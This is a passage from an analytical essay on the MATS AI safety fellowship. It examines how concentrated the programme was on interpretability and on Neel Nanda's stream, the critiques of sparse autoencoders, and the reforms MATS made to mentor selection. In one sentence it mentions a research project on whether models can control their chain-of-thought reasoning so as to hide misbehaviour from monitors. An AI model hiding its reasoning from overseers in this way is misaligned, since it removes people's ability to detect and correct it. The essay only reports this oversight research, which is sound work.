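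Akash thought the causation ran both ways, with some people choosing interpretability because they wanted to work at a lab. He also pointed out that MATS picks the mentors, who pick the scholars, so the programme can't treat the cohort's interests as outside its control. ERA, another fellowship, had decided to give two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Kidd replied that MATS had tried to recruit governance mentors and found few.

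Nanda also defended the scholars' preferences, though he acknowledged that as a Google DeepMind employee he was "obviously pretty biased". He thought it would be bad for them to join teams that make models more capable, but that the safety teams did useful work. He argued that whoever builds very advanced AI should have an excellent alignment team, that some research requires direct access to the newest models, and that early-career researchers can learn engineering from the people around them. He was sceptical of inexperienced researchers starting organisations, which he considered much harder than getting a job. For interpretability, he named Apollo and a few university groups as the main alternatives to the laboratories.

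Akash agreed with much of this, and the two positions are compatible: Nanda explains why a scholar trained in interpretability might reasonably join a lab, while Akash asks why MATS trained so many people for whom that was the natural next step. Answering Akash would require comparing the value of another interpretability researcher with that of another person in policy, and neither side offered an estimate.

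#### Motives and later work

The dispute then turned to scholars' motives. Kidd cited mentors' ratings of how strongly scholars wanted to reduce AI risk. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars scored at least 6. Another commenter replied that many mentors worked at the laboratories or closely with them, so they were poor judges of whether someone had joined a laboratory for the wrong reasons.

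Kidd responded that 63% of the scholars rated 5 or lower had a mentor at a laboratory, compared with 27% of those rated higher. Laboratory mentors also gave lower ratings on average, 7.3 against 8.0. He thought they were probably stricter judges and probably also had more scholars with weak motivation. The other commenter found the second explanation much more likely. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and the sample is small. If mentors rated the same 56 scholars as in their other assessments, the 63% is probably five people out of eight.

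The work alumni do is better evidence than motives. In the 2024 survey, only one respondent (1.4%) worked or interned on AI capabilities. MATS first published 7%, then corrected it because some of the people it had counted finished their first full programme too late to be included. Two other alumni in capabilities work replied too late for the statistics, and including them would raise the share to 3 of 74, or 4.1%. All these figures are low, but alumni who had moved to capabilities work might well have ignored a survey from an AI safety programme.

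It would also help to know what share of alumni work at the laboratories, in any role. A reader asked for this when the 2024 survey came out, and MATS promised separate figures. Its 2025 call gives a combined total of more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't show the laboratories' share.

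## Did the pipeline concentrate newcomers on one mentor's agenda?

In the winter of 2023–24, interpretability was the largest research area in MATS, and Nanda had about four times as many scholars as the average for the other mentors. The claim that MATS was training newcomers for one man's research combines three separate complaints: that too many scholars did interpretability, that too many worked under one mentor, and that scholars adopted their mentor's methods without questioning them. A programme can have one of these problems without the others. For example, twenty mentors with three scholars each could all teach the same method, and a mentor with ten scholars could let each of them use a different one.

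### Who has complained

Complaints about interpretability's share are easy to find, and MATS itself made one of the clearest. Rocket and colleagues wrote that mechanistic interpretability had been relatively over-represented that winter, and that they planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". In the comments, Akash argued that MATS's choice of mentors and scholars gave interpretability too much weight and governance too little. A reader of *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* argued that if 100 people already do interpretability, they are probably working on most of the easy problems, so each additional person contributes less. The same reader thought adding people might still be worthwhile if advanced AI is close and the field needs usable results fast.

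Published objections to the number of scholars under Nanda are much harder to find. Nobody objects in the long discussion below the winter retrospective, where Nanda himself cited his ten scholars to show that counting mentors can mislead. The one-mentor complaint is mostly an inference a reader could draw from the published numbers.

The worry that scholars inherit their mentors' methods is older and applies to every mentor. In May 2023, *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* responded to several criticisms of programmes that bring people into AI safety. One was that scholars might defer to their mentors and fail to examine important assumptions, which would lower the standard of reasoning in the field.

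### Interpretability's share of MATS

The published figures count different things, so they don't form a single trend. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Cohort | What the figure counts | All interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Projects | — | about 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Final talks | 52% | 37% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Scholars' research | 44% | — |
| Winter 2023–24 | Mentors | — | about 8 of 23 (35%) |
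| Summer 2024 | Scholars' research, as planned | 35% | — |
| Summer 2024 | Mentors | — | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | Scholars, by their mentor's area | 23% | — |
| Winter 2024–25 | Mentors | 18% | — |

The mentor counts for winter 2023–24 and summer 2024 come from a mentor who commented on the retrospective, and the rest come from MATS.

Mechanistic interpretability rose from about a fifth of projects in the summer of 2023 to 37% of talks the next winter, but part of that rise probably comes from MATS counting talks instead of projects. Nanda's ten scholars worked in pairs on about five projects, so if each scholar gave a talk, each project was counted twice. In a cohort of 63, 37% is about 23 talks. If ten of those talks came from Nanda's scholars and every other scholar had a separate project, mechanistic interpretability would have made up 18 of 58 projects, or 31%, which is still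 well above a fifth.

The two figures for interpretability as a whole that winter, 52% and 44%, also differ, perhaps because a talk can feature interpretability when the scholar's main subject is something else. By either figure, interpretability was by far the largest area. Ryan Kidd of MATS put evaluations and demonstrations at 18% of scholars' research, oversight and control at 17%, agent foundations at 8% and formal verification at 3%. Interpretability talks filled the first day of the two-day symposium.

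Cohort sizes also changed, so the percentages alone don't show how many scholars worked on interpretability. In winter 2023–24, the 44% share was about 28 people. MATS planned to reduce the share to 35% in summer 2024, but in a cohort of about 90 that would have been about 32 people, slightly more than before. The number fell only the following winter, when MATS assigned 18 of its 77 scholars to interpretability mentors.

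### One mentor's share of the scholars

Nanda's ten scholars were 16% of the winter 2023–24 cohort. They were also about 36% of the roughly 28 interpretability scholars, assuming all ten counted as interpretability researchers.

A useful way to describe the whole distribution is the effective number of mentors, which economists use in a similar form to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If pᵢ is the share of scholars who work with mentor i, then

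effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²).

If 20 mentors each have 5% of the scholars, the sum is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 and the effective number is 20. If one mentor has everybody, it is 1. The same quantity equals the square of the number of scholars divided by the sum of the squared group sizes, which is easier to calculate. Nanda had 10 scholars, and if the other 22 mentors had shared the remaining 53 equally, the result would be

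63² / (10² + 53² / 22) = 3,969 / 227.7 ≈ 17.4.

The cohort had 23 mentors, but it was about as concentrated as one split equally among 17. If one scholar were picked at random and then a second pick were made from the same full list, the chance that both picks had the same mentor would be about 1 in 17.

This is the highest possible figure because it assumes the other mentors had equal groups, which they didn't. If, for example, six of them had five scholars each, seven had two and nine had one, the effective number would be 3,969 / 287 ≈ 14.

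Within interpretability, the concentration was greater. If about eight mentors supervised 28 scholars, and the seven besides Nanda had equal groups, the effective number would be

28² / (10² + 18² / 7) = 784 / 146.3 ≈ 5.4.

Nanda also taught more people than he supervised. His training phase had 30 participants, 20 of whom didn't continue with him. Adding those 20 to the 63 scholars gives 83 people who took part in some phase that winter, and Nanda taught 36% of them. This figure best supports the concern about his influence on beginners, though a month of remote training influences people much less than ten weeks of supervision.

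Nanda's share of places has since fallen. The last column of the table gives an upper limit because it is based on the assumptions that each scholar has one mentor and that all the other mentors have groups of equal size.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | With Nanda | Nanda's share | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 9 | 15% | 13 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 10 | 16% | 17 |
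| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 8 | 8% | 46 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | about 8 | about 7% | 76 |

The figures for the whole cohort in 2025 and 2026 come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. Nanda's stream hardly changed in size while the rest of the programme grew, so his share fell. The last two effective numbers are probably much too high, because several mentors often run a stream together, but they don't affect his share.

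### What concentration could cost

Projects that share a method can all fail for the same reason. Suppose MATS supports ten projects. Each method they use has a 50% chance of being sound. A project with a sound method succeeds 60% of the time, and a project with an unsound one always fails. Each project then has a 30% chance of success, and the expected number of successes is three, however many methods there are. But the chance of getting nothing at all varies a lot:

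| Number of methods | Projects per method | Chance that all ten projects fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 26% |
| 5 | 2 | 7% |
| 10 | 1 | 3% |

This is why MATS wants to back many approaches at once. Spreading projects out works this well only when the alternatives are equally promising. If the second method has a 10% chance of being sound instead of 50%, moving half of the projects to it lowers the expected number of successes from 3 to 1.8 and reduces the chance of total failure only from 50% to 46%. Someone who thinks interpretability is much more promising than the other agendas can therefore accept the arithmetic and still want most scholars to work on interpretability. But experienced researchers disagree about which agendas are promising, and a programme has no good way to tell who is right before the research is done.

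Concentration can also leave important problems without researchers. *The Field of AI Alignment* suggests this could arise without any influential mentor, because selection favours people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to do. It gives the example of two new graduates who enter the field through a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp and take up different problems. Someone who picks a tractable problem is more likely to have a result after three months, and mentors and funders consider results when deciding who continues. Interpretability on small models suits this process well.

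The essay grants that the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones. It is also hard to see what a fellowship could give beginners other than tractable problems. But the argument is still a reason to treat interpretability's popularity among people who stay in the field as weak evidence that it deserves its share.

MATS worried that about 60 scholars could steer a field of about 500 technical researchers. A single cohort has a limited effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 500 worked on interpretability, and that everyone from a cohort like winter 2023–24's joined the field and kept their subject. Interpretability's share would rise from 20% to about 23%, and after four such cohorts, or two years, to about 28%. The real effect would be smaller, since some scholars were already in the field and others leave it or change subject. Still, the effect builds up if each cohort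 has the same mix, which is a drawback of MATS's approach at the time of focusing on improving the next programme instead of planning far ahead.

Nanda's personal share of that growth is smaller but not trivial. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, writes that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers by August 2025. If "hundreds" means 300 to 500 people and most of the 50 stayed, roughly one in six to one in ten of the field's researchers had worked with him.

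### What concentration could buy

The simplest defence is that people wanted to do interpretability. Kidd reported that it was the most popular research area among both the 1,331 applicants and the 54 potential mentors whose interests MATS had data on before the summer of 2024. A programme that gave most of its places to other subjects would have had to turn away some stronger applicants in favour of weaker ones.

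However, the pipeline helped create this demand. ARENA's organisers thought interpretability was popular partly because courses had produced so much teaching material for it. Akash made a similar point about MATS, which chooses the mentors whose names attract applicants. Another commenter thought funding had also shaped the pool, because funders favoured research that people could do at the large AI companies. Demand is a good reason for MATS to offer interpretability places, but it can't show how many would be best for the field.

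A second defence is that good mentors are scarce, so it makes sense to give the best ones more scholars. This was persuasive in 2022 and 2023, but less so by the winter of 2024–25, when 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 scholars between them, and MATS expected to admit 80. Those numbers don't settle the matter, because the applicants varied in quality. Advisers rated them out of 10, and MATS generally accepted those with an average of 7 or more, plus some between 5 and 7 who added variety. So MATS might have to choose between giving an excellent mentor a ninth scholar and giving a first scholar to someone whose average was 5.5, and either choice could be reasonable.

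Scholars in a large group working on one agenda also learn faster than scholars spread across unrelated agendas, because they can share teaching, software and advice.

Once libraries, exercises and experienced peers exist for SAEs, they also make the topic harder to leave. Another SAE project will look easier than anything else, even if the remaining questions about SAEs are less valuable, and a beginner with ten weeks has little reason to take on the extra work of starting something new. MATS can offset this a little by reserving places for unproven agendas, which is one purpose of its interest in "exploration value".

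Supporters of interpretability have also argued that the work doesn't need to be justified so soon. A commenter on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* wrote that some very speculative bets are worth making without a clear account of how they will help, and that it is fine for many of the people working on them not to worry about this. That is a sensible view of young fields, and several of the findings from MATS came from curiosity about a single attention head or neuron. The argument supports putting some resources into interpretability, but it is a poor argument for giving it 44% of a cohort, because the other agendas were speculative too.

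### Whether scholars took over their mentor's methods

MATS tried in several ways to keep scholars from deferring to their mentors. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* describes telling scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without assuming the mentor is right. MATS also required a written research plan, invited speakers who disagreed with one another, and encouraged scholars to take ownership of their projects. Several scholars had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

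It also pointed out that scholars spend far more time with their peers than with their mentors. But scholars generally shared an office with their own stream, so the peers they saw most had the same mentor. To counter this, MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups.

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS ran seven weekly discussion groups on questions such as how hard alignment is and which research to prioritise, but they didn't go very well. Rocket and colleagues report that the median scholar attended four, and that over half would have preferred fewer. Some found the material too basic, and others resented losing half a day as deadlines approached. One scholar did say that the random groups had helped them meet more of the cohort. MATS then decided to make the sessions voluntary, which saved time for scholars who didn't need them but probably also lost some of those who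 would have benefited most from hearing another view.

None of this shows how much scholars deferred to their mentors. Sparse autoencoders are a better test because many scholars used them and researchers later found serious problems with them.

#### Where the SAE papers came from

MATS doesn't seem to have published a count of projects that used SAEs, so any count has to start from the papers. Eleven papers with fellows among their authors give a rough picture, though they are not a complete list. Nanda co-authored seven:

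- the papers on attention layers, transcoders, known and unknown names, and the lack of a single correct dictionary
- the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs
- a set of tests for SAEs by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Samuel Marks and Nanda

The other four are Cunningham's original SAE paper, Chanin's on feature absorption, Chalnev's on steering, and one by Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Sharkey on how to judge an SAE. Nanda influenced two of these indirectly, through his former scholars. Bloom mentored Chanin's team, and Conmy co-authored Chalnev's paper.

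Nanda therefore contributed to most of this work, but he didn't start it at MATS. Cunningham's co-authors in the summer of 2023 included Sharkey but not Nanda. By August 2026, MATS listed 1,062 citations for that paper, 924 for the representation engineering paper from Hendrycks's stream, and 149 for the sentiment paper from Nanda's. Papers that introduce a method tend to be cited more than those that study one case, but the two most cited papers here came from outside Nanda's stream, so it would be strange to describe that summer's interpretability research as one mentor's agenda.

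Not everyone under Nanda worked on SAEs. The papers on copy suppression, sentiment and refusal got their main results by other methods, such as patching and ablation. MATS also lists interpretability papers from the summer of 2024 that Nanda didn't supervise and that aren't about SAEs, including Gross's proofs about small networks and Garriga-Alonso's study of planning in Sokoban.

#### Who found the problems

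Scholars produced much of the criticism of SAEs. Chanin and colleagues showed that a latent could look reliable but fail on particular words. Leask and colleagues showed that larger SAEs don't converge on a complete list of basic features. Nanda co-authored the Leask paper, so his scholars were probably free to question the method.

Two further papers that MATS lists under summer 2024 question how researchers judge SAEs. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey argue that training only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide SAEs. For example, an SAE trained on pictures of handwritten digits could have a latent for every picture in the training set. It would reconstruct each picture perfectly using one latent at a time, but nobody would learn how digits are made up. The researchers propose counting the total information needed to communicate the activations through the SAE. By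 that measure, the best SAEs for digits had latents for meaningful line segments rather than memorised digits or tiny fragments.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SAEs are useful for a task. They started with a classifier that relied partly on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting someone's profession. They then removed the latents unrelated to the real task and checked whether the classifier stopped using the cue. In the original version of this test, a person chose which latents to remove, but Karvonen and colleagues had a language model choose so that they could compare many SAEs.

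The criticism came within about a year of Cunningham's paper, much of it from the same small community. One advantage of concentration is that people who know a method well can find its faults quickly. But most of these scholars wanted better SAEs, or better ways to compare them, and didn't ask whether the field should use something else. In March 2025, Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind published the comparison that did most to change his mind, which was between SAEs and linear probes. Gurnee had already used probes at MATS in the winter of 2022–23, and Chanin's team had compared them with SAEs at identifying first letters. A more varied group might have made the wider comparison earlier, although nobody can know this.

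The SAE papers fit a mild version of the complaint. Scholars took up the questions and tools that interested their mentors, then freely criticised the results within that framework. Most doctoral students do the same, and beginners have to trust somebody's judgement about what is worth trying, but the downside is greater when a third of a subject's newcomers trust the same person.

### When Nanda changed his mind

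Nanda grew more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability from mid-2024, and his team deprioritised fundamental SAE research in March 2025. Wiblin summarises his later view as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. By September 2025, he was advising newcomers to favour more pragmatic research. He still considered interpretability valuable but argued that no single approach would guarantee alignment, which is close to the argument for a varied portfolio.

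His scholars' work changed too. For summer 2025, MATS lists Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan under Nanda with a project on interpreting chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. They studied this text sentence by sentence, which was very different from Chughtai's earlier attempt to recover an algorithm from a network's weights.

Nanda was not responsible for all of this shift. In the same cohort, Yueh-Han Chen worked with Tomek Korbak on whether models can control their chains of thought and so hide misbehaviour from anyone monitoring them. MATS filed that project under oversight and control. Two streams with different starting points had both begun studying chains of thought, probably because the newest models had started to write long ones.

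Nanda's change of mind is useful evidence for critics of MATS's mix in 2023–24, because about 28 scholars had entered a subject whose best-known teacher soon gave up on its most ambitious aim, fully reverse engineering networks. But much of the scholars' work never depended on that aim. Steering vectors, probes and the refusal direction all have uses even if nobody ever explains a whole model. The disappointing SAE results also came partly from the work that critics thought excessive, since researchers had to build many SAEs to learn their limits.

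The change also shows an advantage of short fellowships over longer training. A doctoral student who started an SAE thesis in 2023 might have been committed to it until 2027, whereas Nanda takes a new group every six months and can give it new problems. Earlier scholars had to adjust on their own. Skills such as patching, designing controls and doubting one's own results transfer easily to other research, and Rushing's move to AI control suggests alumni can leave the subject. Nanda observed in 2024 that scholars often, but not always, want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS.

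The new direction depends on one person's judgement as much as the old one did. If Nanda is wrong about ambitious interpretability, the largest source of trained newcomers will have moved away from it. Sharkey's stream reduces this risk somewhat, because parameter decomposition is still an attempt to break a network's computation into understandable parts.

### What MATS changed

MATS set up the advisory board it had promised in time for the winter of 2024–25. From a list of about 100 candidates it invited about 30 people, of whom 12 were available. These advisers rated the mentor applicants closest to their own expertise and suggested how many scholars each should have. MATS looked mainly at the average ratings, then adjusted for variety, partly because it suspected that its sample of advisers was biased.

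It had some reason to. Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, and both Nanda and Sharkey were among them. Yet interpretability researchers did worst in the selection:

| Area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
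| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

MATS accepted 29% of the people who applied to mentor in interpretability and 50% of other mentor applicants. MATS says it deliberately reduced interpretability's share and increased evaluations, oversight and control, so the gap doesn't show that the interpretability applicants were worse. The accepted interpretability mentors had the largest groups on average, so the area had 18% of the mentors but 23% of the scholars.

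The formula for the effective number of mentors can also measure the spread across research areas. Using Kidd's figures for winter 2023–24, and counting the remaining 10% as one more area, it gives about 3.7 effective areas. For winter 2024–25, it gives 4.4 out of a possible 5. The comparison is rough because MATS divided the research into different areas for the two cohorts, but the mix had clearly become more even.

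Outsiders couldn't check the process very well. A commenter argued that MATS should name its advisers, because knowing how many worked in each field gave readers little basis for deciding whether to trust them. MATS had promised not to name them without their consent, because it thought anonymity made ratings more honest. It later named ten of the 12. For summer 2025, it added five advisers, including Ben Garfinkel and three people who had mentored in or written about areas far from interpretability, such as cooperation between AI systems.

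Since then, MATS has published less about its research mix. The summer 2025 cohort kept the same five areas, but MATS doesn't give the share of each on the cohort's page. By 2026, MATS had combined interpretability with control, oversight, evaluations, red-teaming and robustness in one large empirical track, defined by method rather than by a single agenda. This may reflect how researchers now work, since a project on monitoring chains of thought could belong to several of the old areas. But readers can't tell from the size of the combined track whether interpretability is growing or shrinking.

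The mix affects who gets in as well as what they study. MATS finds that interpretability streams emphasise mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams put more emphasis on software engineering and soft skills. A smaller share for interpretability therefore probably makes entry easier for experienced engineers and harder for mathematicians. Nanda's selection is again an exception, because it still ran alongside the central process in summer 2026.

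A smaller share of fellows working on interpretability does not necessarily mean fewer of them. If interpretability had kept its 23% share in the summer of 2026, about 28 of the 120 fellows would have worked on it, the same number as in the winter of 2023–24, when MATS thought it had too many. MATS says it has also added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations, and that it moved from two programmes a year to three with its first autumn cohort in 2026. At a 23% share, three cohorts of 120 would train about 84 interpretability researchers a year.
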